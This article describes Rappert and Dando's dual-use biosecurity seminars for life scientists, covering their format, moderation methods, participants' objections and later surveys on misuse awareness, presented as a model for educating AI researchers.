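# Rappert and Dando's dual-use seminars as a model for educating AI researchers about misuse

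## What the seminars were and why they were held

Rappert and Dando's dual-use seminars were discussion sessions, usually an hour long, in which practising life scientists considered how someone else might use research like theirs for hostile purposes. Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, a biologist and arms-control scholar at the University of Bradford, held the first ones in British university departments in October 2004. They wanted to alert scientists to a problem few seemed to have thought about, and to learn how they reasoned about it once it was raised. The seminars were both teaching and social research. With the participants' consent, Rappert and Dando recorded the discussions, and each analysed the transcripts separately.

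Dando's *Biographical Sketch* describes a degree in zoology, a doctorate in neuroscience and some years of biological research, followed by a Ministry of Defence fellowship on how to help people make better decisions in crises. Dando moved to Bradford's Department of Peace Studies in 1979, worked on nuclear arms control for a decade, and turned to biological weapons after the first Gulf War. A month before the first seminar, Bradford published Rappert's paper on what a code of rules for the life sciences might do against biological weapons.

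### Dual use and the treaty

Knowledge, techniques and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and hostile purposes. For example, research on how a virus escapes the immune system can help people design vaccines or defeat them. Misuse here means deliberate harmful use, by someone else, of research done for good ends. This excludes laboratory accidents, where nobody intends harm, and weapons programmes, where the researchers intend it from the start. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a US report that appeared shortly before the seminars began and shaped much of their content.

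The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), in force since 1975, is the international treaty that prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Its Article IV obliges each member state to take whatever measures are necessary, within its own territory, to "prohibit and prevent" those activities. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, a 2006 paper by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, emphasises the duty to prevent. A government can prohibit something by passing a law, but preventing it is harder. Where the danger lies in the misuse of ordinary civil research, prevention depends partly on whether the people doing that research can recognise the danger. The member states had accepted a version of this at their 1996 review conference, where they noted the importance of including information about the treaty in textbooks and in medical, scientific and military education.

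The treaty has no system for checking that its members comply. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added one failed in 2001. By Dando's account, the member states then looked for smaller steps they could still agree on. Codes of conduct for scientists were one of these steps.

### The mousepox experiment

The case that Rappert and Dando came to rely on most was a pest-control project. A team of Australian researchers wanted to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, so they genetically altered the mousepox virus in the hope that it would leave the animals infertile. The altered virus killed them instead. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, the most surprising result was that it also killed mice with a natural resistance to mousepox and mice that had recently been vaccinated against it.

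The team published its results in the *Journal of Virology* in early 2001. The work alarmed security analysts because mousepox is a relative of smallpox. If a comparable change had a comparable effect in a poxvirus that infects people, vaccination might offer little protection against the disease. It was conjecture that the effect would carry over to people, but a hostile reader of the article would have learned from scientists with no hostile purpose that it was possible in mice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* records accusations from within the scientific community that the work gave bioterrorists a roadmap for overcoming smallpox vaccines.

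The popular science magazine *New Scientist* also ran the story, under a headline about "the ultimate bioweapon". Rappert and colleagues quote one of the Australian researchers as telling the magazine that the team wanted to warn the general population. This raised the question of whom to tell, in addition to whether to publish. A scientist might think it right to inform other virologists of a danger but reckless to inform everybody.

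Mousepox was a good case for discussion because it is awkward for anyone designing rules. A pre-project review, which checks for misuse risk before research begins, might well have let the experiment through, because the team was trying to cause infertility and did not expect the lethal result. A pre-publication review, which checks results before they are published or released, would have happened after the knowledge existed. It is debatable how far anyone could have foreseen the outcome, since Dando and Rappert (2005) point out in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* that articles illustrating a similar possibility were in the open literature before 2001.

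### Why 2004

The mousepox article might have remained a specialists' worry had it not been for the events of that autumn. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters laced with anthrax to US senators and media figures. The letters infected twenty-two people, five of whom died, according to *Dual-use decision making*. Press interest in the mousepox work revived at once. The letters also turned suspicion on scientists themselves. US officials said that the sender was most likely a microbiologist based in the United States who had obtained the strain from a culture collection, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes how such statements raised doubts about whether the public could trust the profession. (The FBI closed the case in 2010 with the conclusion that the sender had worked at a US Army biodefence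 laboratory.)

Legislators first responded with controls on materials. By 2002, both the United States and Britain had passed laws that set conditions on the handling of dangerous agents. Such laws cover stocks of anthrax but not published methods, and the mousepox case was about published knowledge.

A committee of the US National Academies took on the problem of knowledge. People usually call it the Fink Committee, after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink; the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* dates the release of its report to 2003, and the published volume, the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), followed. The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern", which it thought should need approval before anyone carried them out. They are experiments that would:

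- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a disease agent more virulent, or a harmless one virulent;
- make a disease agent spread more easily;
- change the range of species that it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox result relates to at least the first and third of these. The committee wanted the existing local biosafety committees, which oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions, to handle the approvals, and it proposed a new national board above them. It expected the list of seven to grow as the science advanced.

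The proposal depended heavily on scientists' judgement, because a researcher who does not recognise an experiment as worrying will not think to submit it for review. In its first recommendation, the committee therefore asked professional societies and similar bodies to create programmes to teach scientists about the dual use dilemma and their own part in reducing its risks. Dando knew the report well because he had been one of its external reviewers.

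Others were making similar requests. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, urged universities in 2002 to consider formally including ethical issues in their science courses, certainly for postgraduates. A 2004 meeting it sponsored with the Wellcome Trust concluded that scientists at all levels needed training in their legal and ethical responsibilities. Rappert and colleagues collected many such appeals and compared them with the teaching that had followed, which they judged "rather modest". Much of it consisted of online modules, summer courses and workshops, some of which covered laboratory safety or the history of biological weapons rather than the possible misuse of a scientist's own results.

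After the failure of 2001, the BTWC's member states agreed to hold annual meetings on particular topics. The topic for 2005 was "the content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists", with experts due to meet in Geneva in June and the member states in December. A code of conduct sets out what the members of a profession owe to one another and to the public, and it depends largely on their willingness to follow it. Delegates could draft one without consulting working biologists, but Dando and Rappert thought such a code would work less well than one that scientists had helped to shape. They set out to report scientists' views to the delegates in time for the meetings.

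They already had reason to expect that the answer might be "not much", because when they interviewed British life scientists in academia in 2002 and 2003, they found little awareness of dual use. That finding was a reason not to use a questionnaire, which collects opinions that people already hold. Many respondents might also have misread or dismissed the questions. Rappert and Dando also feared that scientists would take questions about misuse as an accusation and become defensive. So they chose a seminar, in which they could supply the facts of a case and then let colleagues argue about it.

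### How far the seminars spread

The first series ran from October 2004 to May 2005. Dando and Rappert count 25 seminars, including two pilots. Twenty-four took place in the United Kingdom (eighteen in England, three in Scotland, two in Wales and one in Northern Ireland) and one in Germany. The audiences were staff and students in university life-science departments and always included people doing practical research.

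Rappert and Dando then held seminars abroad to see whether the British results were peculiar to Britain. They chose the Netherlands because its tradition of making science policy by consensus might make its scientists more open to oversight. They chose the United States because it had seen a long public debate about misuse and a great deal of new money for biodefence, and South Africa because it had recently had a biological weapons programme. Finland was not in the original plan and was added through Dando's contacts with its foreign ministry. By late 2006, Rappert and colleagues report, the total had reached 51 seminars with some 1,500 participants across the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, the United States and Finland.

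The seminar counts in the two papers differ by one, which is inconsequential. For the same months, the 2005 paper gives 24 British seminars and one German seminar, while the 2006 paper gives 25 and one. The national numbers add up to 51 only with the higher British figure (25 British, 12 American, seven South African, four Dutch, two Finnish and one German). A seminar held after the first paper was finished would explain the difference.

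In an undated account, Dando says the seminar reached over 2,500 people in 13 countries. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence-studies institute, credits Rappert and Dando with pioneering this kind of education in the mid-2000s and puts the initial number of seminars at ninety. Together, these numbers imply about 28 people per seminar, close to the average of about 29 from the 2006 totals. But the 2,500 is Dando's own count, and it lacks the country-by-country breakdown that supports the earlier figures.

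### Where the evidence comes from

Two papers from the University of Bradford report the seminars at first hand. The earlier, "Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences: Some Insights from UK Academia" (May 2005), was a briefing for the diplomats who would meet in Geneva the following month. It describes the method and the arguments that scientists made. Its analysis draws on 17 of the 25 seminars (the two pilots and 15 others), and it notes that the later ones were broadly consistent. The university repository's cover sheet gives the wrong title, "The BTWC Protocol Implementation: Practical Considerations". The correct title is printed on the paper itself and appears in Rappert's publication list in the University of Exeter's *Online Publications Related to Education Engagements with the Life Sciences*.

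The second paper appeared in 2006, before the BTWC's sixth review conference. Marie Chevrier, of the University of Texas at Dallas, joined Rappert and Dando as an author. The three re-examine the British seminars, compare them with those held abroad and describe two teaching aids that grew out of them, a video recording and a role-play exercise. Their account of what went wrong in the seminars is also more candid than the one in the first paper. Both papers are limited as evidence because the people who designed and led the seminars also interpreted them. Both end with a call for governments to do more of this kind of education.

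*Education and Ethics in the Life Sciences* (2010), which Rappert edited for the Australian National University's press, has eighteen contributors, ranging from virologists to specialists in ethics and security. They discuss attempts in many countries to make scientists aware of security concerns, and consider more generally what ethics teaching can achieve. The book is useful for later experience and reassessments, but the two Bradford papers remain the main record of the seminars themselves.

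Most AI researchers, like most biologists, mean no harm, but the papers, code and trained models they release can serve purposes they never had in mind. Because so much of this work spreads as information, securing laboratories does little to prevent misuse, and researchers themselves make many of the decisions about what to build and publish. Rappert and Dando spent several years working out how to get biologists in the same position to discuss such decisions with their colleagues.

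## How to plan and run a seminar

After ruling out a questionnaire, Rappert and Dando adapted the focus group, in which a moderator leads a small group, usually five to nine people, through prepared topics. They chose this over individual interviews, which would have let them explain each case and follow up each answer, because they wanted scientists to talk to each other rather than to an outsider. People in a focus group react to one another and sometimes change their minds, so a listener hears the reasons behind their opinions as well as the opinions. Rappert and colleagues also expected less hostility, because a question about the misuse of someone's research is easier to take from a colleague than from a visitor.

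### Finding an audience

Rappert and Dando asked for slots in the regular research seminars that many university departments hold and expect their staff to attend. For the British series, they contacted 85 departments in 75 universities. Sometimes they knew a member of the department who could propose the session, but usually they found out who organised the seminars and approached that person. Several departments had no seminar series. They held 25 sessions in Britain, so about three in ten approaches succeeded.

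The regular seminar slot brought in people who would have skipped a special event on biological weapons because they thought it had nothing to do with them. It also brought in students, and staff who ran undergraduate courses or ethics modules and could include the subject in their teaching. A department makes many of its decisions as a group, and Rappert and Dando wanted to meet that group with its usual mixture of confident professors and quiet newcomers, because it would have to carry out any future rules on misuse.

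The drawback was that the groups were large. Attendance averaged 25, nearly three times the upper limit of an ordinary focus group, and in some sessions many attendees never spoke. Rappert and Dando's slides for a US government advisory board, *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives*, put their British audience at over 600 people, which is consistent with that average.

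Recruitment abroad depended heavily on who approached the institutions. In the Netherlands, the national academy of sciences endorsed the seminars, supplied contacts and told research directors that the visitors would pay their own travel. Rappert and Dando hoped for at least eight sessions but got four. Rappert and colleagues suspect that the Dutch contacts saw little relevance in the topic. In South Africa, Rappert and Dando left the arrangements to Chandré Gould of the Institute for Security Studies, who had studied the country's former weapons programme and knew people in its universities. Only one of the research-active universities she approached declined, and seven seminars took place within two weeks. With so few countries to compare, this is only weak evidence that a well-connected local organiser helps more than an official letter of support.

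On the day, the departmental organiser introduced Rappert and Dando and gave the seminar's title. Participants received printed copies of the slides and details of the project. Rappert and Dando promised not to identify any person or institution in their analysis, and nobody objected to the recording. After each set of seminars, they reported back to the participants.

### The slides

The two moderators built the hour around short cases, each followed by a question. They told the audience repeatedly that they wanted to find out what participants thought, and they tried to stay on a slide until everyone who wished to speak had done so. Between a title slide and a page of references, the later British seminars followed this order:

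| What the moderators presented | What they asked |
|---|---|
| The aims of the project | No question for discussion |
| The mousepox experiment and its results | No question for discussion |
| Its publication, given that the result was unforeseen | Should it have appeared in the *Journal of Virology*? In *New Scientist*? |
| Similar results published earlier | What options are there for publishing such research? |
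| The experiment itself, supposing that someone had recognised the danger beforehand | Should the team have done it? |
| Later experiments on related animal viruses | Should scientists always try to anticipate the future? |
| A national oversight committee of the kind the Fink Committee proposed | Would it be helpful or dangerous if countries around the world had one? |
| British and international work on codes of conduct | Questions from the chair of the 2005 treaty meetings |

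After the invasion of Iraq, many British academics were suspicious of American security policy, so the moderators described the Fink Committee's system and then asked about it as something many countries might adopt. This wording kept the discussion on whether the system would work. Dando and Rappert included the slide on later experiments because they thought that discussing mousepox alone might miss the point. A single experiment can look harmless while its research programme moves step by step towards viruses that infect people.

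The moderators rarely got beyond eight to ten slides in the hour because the first ones provoked so much discussion. Their early plans seem to have been more ambitious. An undated slide set by Rappert and Dando, *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual-Use Research*, matches their description of the first seminars and contains eleven questions, which would leave little more than five minutes for each. It starts with the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus and goes on to the 1918 influenza virus, secrecy among geneticists and drugs that incapacitate people. The later slide sequence dropped most of these topics. Anyone planning a seminar should assume that the group will not reach the last few slides, and put the essential questions near the start.

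By 2006 the seminar material had settled into three blocks, on the communication, funding and oversight of research. Funding had not been a separate block before, and the moderators made it one because they had struggled with one particular argument.

### Restating, drawing out and probing

Rappert and Dando wanted to learn the assumptions behind participants' opinions, since a list of opinions alone was of little use to them. They prepared probes, follow-up questions or slides meant to bring those assumptions out. Probes were hard to insert into a fast discussion, so the moderators settled on a routine. They restated what they had heard, said what they took it to mean and what seemed to follow from it, and only then asked the speaker to say more.

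One participant defended the poliovirus synthesis by saying that it had finally shown people in government how easy such experiments were. The moderator asked whether this meant that the work was justified because government needed to know, and the participant agreed. This gave the group a claim about informing officials that it could examine, instead of only an expression of support for the experiment. In another seminar, a participant doubted that a local committee could make sensible recommendations at the planning stage. The moderator restated this as a practical objection to what might still be a good idea. This separated two questions that the participant had combined, whether oversight was desirable and whether it was feasible.

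The moderators also used slides to probe the audience's views. Nearly every British audience favoured open publication of the mousepox result, usually because "we need to know". The moderators then showed the *New Scientist* story and asked who "we" were. People who had agreed about informing other scientists disagreed sharply about informing the public. The next slide presented a less public option. The moderators had heard that British researchers with a similar result had informed the safety authorities and published without mentioning weapons. They could not confirm the story, and used it as a possibility to discuss.

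The hardest argument to handle was the inevitability argument, the claim that restraint is futile because someone will do or publish the work anyway. It threatened the whole design of the seminar, because the early slides were meant to find the point at which participants would begin to worry. They moved from poliovirus through the growing speed of virus synthesis to the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions. But someone who believes that all research will happen regardless has no reason to worry more about one case than another. The moderators dropped the slides on speed and influenza.

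Next the moderators tried a slide on the rapid growth of American biodefence research. They hoped participants would notice that governments had chosen to pay for this work and could have chosen otherwise, and would challenge one another. When participants did not, the moderators wrote a slide that made the challenge outright. It summarised what earlier audiences had said and compared the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the money newly available for likely weapon agents. The comparison implied that science does not simply take its course, because money makes such a difference to which diseases people study. The slide usually stopped whatever discussion there had been.

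Changing the timing revived discussion. The moderators first asked what lay behind the claim of inevitability, then returned to it only when a related point arose, such as the difficulty of getting research funded. Dando and Rappert report "much more dialogue" as a result. They give no count, and they had also become more practised by then, so the improvement may not be due to timing alone. But timing plausibly helped, because a scientist who has just complained that good projects go unfunded has already supplied a counterexample to inevitability, and the moderator only has to ask how the two statements fit together. A slide shown at the end of the hour, by contrast, comes across as the visitors' judgment of what the audience has said.

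The moderators also prompted discussion by contrasting two claims that were hard to reconcile. Many participants said that once a result existed, nothing could stop it from spreading, because "the genie was out of the bottle". Some said that publication was fairly safe, because few people could repeat an experiment from the limited detail in an article. But withholding some of the detail might slow the spread of results that are so hard to repeat, and publishing results is not so safe if they spread easily. When both claims came up in one seminar, the moderators invited the speakers to discuss the difference, and when only one came up, they supplied the other.

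The claims don't strictly contradict each other. As one participant pointed out, people change laboratories every few years and take their methods with them, so expertise can spread even where people learn little from articles. But this is more precise than the claim about the genie, and it suggests different precautions. A good probe leads participants to make claims this precise without telling them which side to take.

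### What the moderators found hard

The moderators tried to keep their own views out of the discussion. Early on they sometimes offered opinions, but found that this ended more exchanges than it started. Later they gave only a general statement of their concerns at the end, if there was time.

Rappert and Dando were neutral only about the answers. They chose the cases, wrote the questions, and decided who spoke and when to move on. They also knew far more about security policy than almost anyone in the room. Even in the United States, where participants were better informed, people rarely challenged the moderators' facts, so the quotations and figures on the slides largely set the terms of the debate, however fairly the moderators treated each speaker. Rappert and colleagues acknowledge this influence openly.

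Participants asked about the moderators' motives in two of 24 British seminars, but in five of the seven in South Africa, where some people saw concern about bioterrorism as an American preoccupation and thought the moderators were promoting it. This objection could end a discussion as effectively as the inevitability argument, and the moderators had no good follow-up question for it. They had included some examples from outside the United States, but concluded that future seminars would need a better way to get participants to discuss the objection.

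Rappert and Dando never settled what to do when a participant got something wrong. An uncorrected error could mislead the audience, particularly when other people built on it, but correcting every error would turn the session into a lecture and teach participants to wait for the expert's ruling. They generally gave further information when someone asked for it and otherwise held back after posing a question. This practice does not address what to do when an error matters and nobody asks for more information.

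Another drawback of restraint was that relevant points often went undiscussed if no participant raised them, because the moderators would not argue for them themselves. An audience that knows little about a subject is likely to miss many such points. A moderator can introduce some of them by attributing an argument to an earlier seminar, as Rappert and Dando occasionally did, though this is not strictly neutral.

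Senior staff often lead and control departmental seminars, so a session held in the department's regular slot takes on the same hierarchy. Specialists could also dominate. The moderators chose speakers so as to include as many people as possible, because they thought questions about misuse were partly ethical and nobody needed special expertise to contribute, but this could only partly solve the problem in an hour with 25 people.

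### Reaching more people

Rappert and colleagues judged the seminars effective at raising awareness but inefficient. Each session took negotiation, travel and an hour's work by experienced moderators, and reached about 29 people. At that rate, reaching 10,000 scientists would take about 340 seminars. The team produced two teaching aids to spread the method with less effort.

One of the teaching aids was a film of the seminar Rappert and Dando held at the New York Academy of Sciences on 28 March 2006. The Academy recorded the seminar and put it online for free. The film runs for about an hour and a quarter, according to the University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research*, a web page about the teaching aids. Because any one audience raises only some of the possible arguments, the film came with anonymous extracts from other seminars, the moderators' reasons for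 asking each question, and further questions for viewers. A science journalist who attended added a written account.

The film's makers were frank about its weaknesses. The audience did not come from a single university department, so it might not have been typical, although its arguments resembled those heard elsewhere. For the same reason, the film does not show instructors how to handle professors and students in one room. The discussion was also less lively than usual, probably because of the recording equipment, and the policies discussed were mostly American. A more basic limitation is that nobody can ask viewers to explain their answers. A teacher can partly make up for this by stopping the film and putting its questions to the class, but then needs the moderator's skills.

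The other aid was a role play, meant to let ordinary instructors run the session themselves. Marie Chevrier, who had designed such exercises before, watched three of the American seminars and then worked with Rappert and Dando on the materials. Assigned roles guarantee a range of opinion in a class of similar students, and they let people try out a controversial position without claiming it as their own. The characters, which the team based on what they had heard in real seminars, included students, scientists of various ranks, a public health official, a police officer, a science reporter and a Greenpeace scientist. A one-page sheet gave each character a general outlook and a motto, but no lines. The team wrote some roles, such as the reporter, so that the players would ask probing questions and the instructor would have fewer to ask.

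They tried the exercise at an American university with 22 people and 11 roles, with two people playing each role. Participants each took the next role sheet as they entered and had a few minutes to read it. Chevrier and Dando led the session, which took about 50 minutes, while Rappert sat among the participants and afterwards opened a discussion of how it had gone. Reactions were favourable. One senior scientist said that people tend to think their own views are average, and that playing a role makes them realise how different other people's views can be.

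The pilot also exposed several faults. Graduate students assigned forceful roles still hesitated to assert themselves in front of self-assured professors. Some participants found it hard to argue for a position they rejected and wanted to give their own view immediately. The slides still relied too much on presenters knowing from experience what to say and how to move between topics.

The team shortened the role sheets and let players add their own opinion after giving their character's. They split crowded slides, attached background notes, and wrote transitions between topics. They also made the follow-up questions "Why?" and "What implications?" fade in on the screen after the main question, so that an instructor would not have to remember to ask them. They added five roles, including a university press officer and a representative of the biotechnology industry, for a total of 16. The finished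 packet fits a 90-minute class.

Rappert, Dando and Chevrier's slides for the role play, *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research*, end with questions for a debriefing. One asks participants whether they have arguments that none of the characters put forward. This is a simple way to bring out points that nobody has raised, and an ordinary seminar could use it too. The changes do less to address differences in rank, which matter most when staff and students take part together. The main question is still whether an instructor with no background in the subject could lead the role play from the written materials. The pilot could not answer it because two of the designers led the sessions.

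Others wanted a format that needed no moderator. Dando (2008), in *Building a BTWC Education Module for Life Scientists*, describes a two-day workshop in South Africa in late 2007, where about 16 people planned an online course. They agreed on its objectives before discussing its content, and Dando found that this cleared up several difficult questions early. They wanted to open with a case about a working scientist who runs into a security problem. Dando suggested returning to the case in each later section, first to explain why the problem arose and then to introduce the relevant treaties and national laws. The organisers also wanted a test at the end, perhaps multiple choice, so that people could prove they had taken the course. Such a test can show whether scientists know what the BTWC prohibits, but nobody is there to ask them the reasons for their answers.

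## What participants knew and argued, and whether the teaching worked

In most groups, fewer than 10% of the audience had heard of the mousepox experiment, although security specialists had been discussing it since 2001. The figure is rough because Rappert and Dando had not planned to measure this and began asking as their surprise at the discussions grew. But they asked the whole room, so the figure includes people who never joined the discussion.

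Rappert and colleagues also counted participants who offered information beyond the slides about policy on misuse, the history of biological weapons, current events or arms control. Across 24 British seminars, 19 people did so, or about 3% of those present, given an average audience of 25. Three of them got it wrong, and most of the rest made only a passing remark, for example that the Soviet Union had once had a weapons programme. The share who knew such things was probably higher, because someone who knew about the treaty might not have mentioned it.

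The discussions gave little sign that participants had thought hard about misuse, though they could have done so without knowing about mousepox. According to Dando and Rappert, participants almost never mentioned the BTWC and rarely understood it when they did. Very few mentioned the security reviews that many leading journals had already introduced for manuscripts. Nobody explained how advances in the life sciences might add to the threat from biological weapons, even to refute the idea. Participants often assumed that governments were watching the literature for dangerous results and preparing countermeasures. That assumption may matter more than the gaps in knowledge, because scientists who hold it have little reason to look for the danger themselves.

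Some participants who had seldom thought about the misuse of research had still thought about its other social effects. One called value-free science a myth and complained that ethics lagged far behind the science.

### The objections

To organise what they had heard, Dando and Rappert imagined two scientists with opposite views. The "security conscious" scientist believes that biological weapons are a serious threat, that research can add to it, and that reviews should and could reduce the danger. The "classic open science" type rejects all of this. Few participants had a complete position of either kind, but Dando and Rappert concluded that arguments of the open-science type clearly predominated. They counted how often different people raised each objection in 15 seminars:

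| Proposal | Objections heard more than ten times | Objections heard five to ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-project review | Someone will do the experiment anyway | Only doing it proves that it works; it raises awareness; it helps people design countermeasures |
| Pre-publication review | The information will get out some other way; scientists are under pressure to publish | Publication raises awareness; it helps people design countermeasures; scientists have a social duty to publish; the work is hard to repeat; censorship endangers science |
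| National review system | Nobody can judge the danger objectively; it will inhibit benign research; people will evade it; British life sciences already have too many rules | People could abuse the system |

These counts show which objections were most common, but not how many scientists agreed with them. About 375 people would have attended 15 seminars of average size, so eleven speakers would be about 3% of them. The tables also leave out arguments in favour of review. The conclusion that sceptics predominated therefore depends on Dando and Rappert's reading of the transcripts.

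Some of the objections are weaker than their frequency suggests. People do sometimes need to know about a danger to prepare for it, but this argument has no obvious limit, because the more dangerous a result is, the more valuable the warning becomes. It would justify almost any experiment unless someone also asks who needs the warning and how much detail they need.

Reviewing conscientious scientists' proposals can address the worry that someone else will misuse their results, even if terrorists never submit proposals. One participant objected that only people who posed no danger would submit their proposals to a committee, while anyone else could work "in the shed in the back garden". That would be a serious objection to a system for catching terrorists, but the worry about the mousepox research was what someone else might do with the results. The researchers themselves were the kind of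 people who would have submitted a proposal.

Participants spoke of the pressure to publish more as an admission than as an argument. When a moderator repeated a phrase from an earlier seminar, "publicise or perish", the room agreed in chorus. Participants in other seminars described the same pressure with distaste and said that funding bodies wanted results hyped. One thought the mousepox team probably knew they should "sit on it", but would publish after putting in so much work.

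Dando and Rappert thought the inevitability argument was fairly easy to dismiss and that careful design could keep new controls from inhibiting good research. They took more seriously the other frequent objections to national review and the damage a publication ban could do to a career. Objective judgement is especially hard. One participant thought a national system was probably impossible because scientists could not agree on what to regulate.

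A University of Maryland project proposed separating the scientific judgement from the social one as a partial solution. A detailed questionnaire would first place a proposed experiment in one of three grades of danger. Local reviewers would handle the lowest grade, which would contain most research, and national or international bodies would handle the other two. Weighing the social harms and benefits would come only after this. Dando and Rappert note that the scheme still depends on someone being able to make that last assessment credibly.

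A minority of participants favoured review. In one early seminar, two people agreed that dangerous work needed a valid reason, and one concluded that some oversight of its purpose was reasonable. Others accepted a national review system mainly as public relations. Participants who distrusted the reviewers objected that the system could be abused, because a national laboratory might reject a good proposal and then secretly do the work itself.

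### How audiences differed

The same arguments about the need to know and the inevitability of science came up everywhere Rappert and Dando held the seminars. They had expected each country to have its own typical answers and to need a substantially revised seminar, but they were mostly wrong.

The American seminars offer the most informative comparison with the British ones. Several people in a typical American session knew about the policy debate, which was rare in Britain, yet the answers in the two countries were broadly similar. Rappert and Dando had also expected more support for biodefence spending, but they heard mixed opinions and repeated complaints that it took money from other health research. If ignorance had been the main reason for British scepticism, the better-informed Americans should have been noticeably less sceptical. However, the comparison is imperfect because nearly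 all of the American host institutions were receiving biodefence funds and so had an interest in the answer.

Participants in two of the four Dutch seminars expressed misgivings about openly publishing the mousepox result. Only three of the 24 British seminars were comparable, with more than one member of staff talking early on about possibly limiting publication. This fits the expectation that Dutch scientists would be more open to oversight, but four seminars are too few to establish a national difference. The two Finnish sessions are even harder to compare because they took place alongside other biosecurity talks, and government officials attended the larger one.

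Rappert and Dando had predicted more scepticism in South Africa than in Britain, because money was scarce and other health problems were pressing, but reactions varied by institution. Of the seven South African audiences, 249 people in all, two were overwhelmingly receptive to the proposed policies and three were overwhelmingly critical. Any of these five would have been an outlier in the other countries. The complaint about an American preoccupation came from the critical audiences.

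The sharpest contrast came from within Britain, where a professor who had organised a seminar for staff asked for a second one, attended mostly by first-year biology students. The students clearly leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. Dando and Rappert had written that they would be greatly surprised if a British audience gave anything but the usual sceptical answers.

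The students' answers showed that many of the seminar's questions had little relevance to people who already wanted controls. Rappert and Dando had revised the questions to challenge experienced sceptics. A balanced set would also have challenged the students on who should decide on restrictions and what drawbacks those restrictions might have.

It is unclear why the students differed. They had no publication record or grants to protect, but they also knew less about how research works and may have deferred more to the visitors. One seminar is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

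### What the seminars could not measure

Rappert and colleagues are almost certainly right that the seminars raised awareness in a narrow sense. If nine people in ten have never heard of the mousepox experiment, an hour discussing it will make more people aware of it. Attendees also told the moderators that they liked the format. But neither paper reports a test before and after the seminar, or any follow-up of what participants remembered or did. Participants could become more aware of misuse without changing how they plan or publish experiments.

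Departments chose whether to host a seminar, and most of the British departments approached did not, so the audiences were not a random sample. If the departments that hosted were more interested in the subject than those that did not, awareness in British life science was even lower than it appeared in the seminars.

The evidence about opinions is weaker than the evidence about awareness, because many attendees never spoke. The first-year seminar gives some reason to suspect that junior people kept quiet about doubts their professors did not share. Dando and Rappert also give no counts for the eight seminars their 2005 analysis left out.

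Rappert and Dando report, as one of their main findings, little evidence that participants regarded biological weapons as a substantial threat. They never asked about this directly, but inferred it from how seldom anyone raised the subject. Some participants may have taken the threat for granted, or thought the seminar leaders had already covered it.

### What later surveys found

Low awareness extended beyond the countries that Rappert and Dando visited. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) lists similar findings about practising life scientists in Australia, Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Uganda and Ukraine. In Switzerland, according to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), awareness depended heavily on the field. Scientists who handled dangerous infectious agents, and some in synthetic biology, said they regularly discussed security and considered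 it when designing experiments. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues and students, and even biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said their university courses had not covered misuse, even where they covered scientific integrity and laboratory safety.

Giulio Mancini and James Revill's survey of 142 European life-science degree courses gives some idea of what universities were teaching a few years after the first seminars. Only 26% of the courses clearly referred to biosecurity and 20% to dual use. Even these figures may overstate how much was taught, because a clear reference could mean a whole module or a few minutes of a lecture.

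A 2007 survey came closer to measuring conduct. The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent it to 10,000 of the association's members. About one in six respondents said they had changed their practice because of concern about misuse, which suggests that awareness can affect what scientists do. But only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who had already acted on the issue were probably more likely to answer. Respondents who reported a change made up roughly 3% of everyone contacted. The survey also does not show that education caused the changes.

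More recently, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed researchers at one leading American university who alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They contacted 347 people in early 2022, received 183 responses, and analysed 127 after excluding people who rushed or failed attention checks. The survey distinguished laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of a laboratory's biological materials, and the release of information that could help others cause harm. The last is closest to the subject of Rappert and Dando's seminars.

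About 70% of participants had received training on accidents, but only 13% had received any on deliberate misuse and 7% on the release of information. Large majorities said their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered misuse or the release of information. Among non-faculty participants (mostly postdoctoral researchers and graduate students), the most common answer was that they had never or almost never considered these risks in their own laboratory's work.

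Greene and colleagues also asked participants how often a typical scientist in the field *should* consider each risk, and compared the answers with how often participants considered it themselves. Only two of 31 considered deliberate misuse at least as often as they said a typical scientist should. Four of six faculty members met their own standard for the release of information, but only four of 22 others did. Yet 93% of those asked agreed at least slightly that they were unofficially responsible for considering the release of information.

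The numbers are small because Greene and colleagues divided participants among different sets of questions. The survey also covers only one university and is nearly five years old. Most participants worked with fairly low-risk organisms, and in 71 of 91 responses they rated the possible harm from their laboratory as little or none. Some of those estimates may be right, but many came from people who had hardly considered the question. Scientists uninterested in the subject were probably less likely to respond, so awareness among those who didn't may be even lower.

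Teaching does not seem to have caught up. In *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, Lee, Chen and Marwaha (2023) judge existing programmes inadequate and propose 17 competencies, in six themes, for undergraduate and graduate students. Their judgement is an argued opinion, not a measurement, but it closely resembles the appeals that preceded the first seminars some twenty years earlier.

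### Whether education is the right remedy

*Education and Ethics in the Life Sciences*, the 2010 book that Rappert edited, raises several doubts about teaching as a response to misuse. One is about the deficiency model, which assumes that people act badly because they lack knowledge, so teaching them will correct how they act. The American seminars are evidence against a simple version of this model, as is the gap between duty and habit that Greene and colleagues found.

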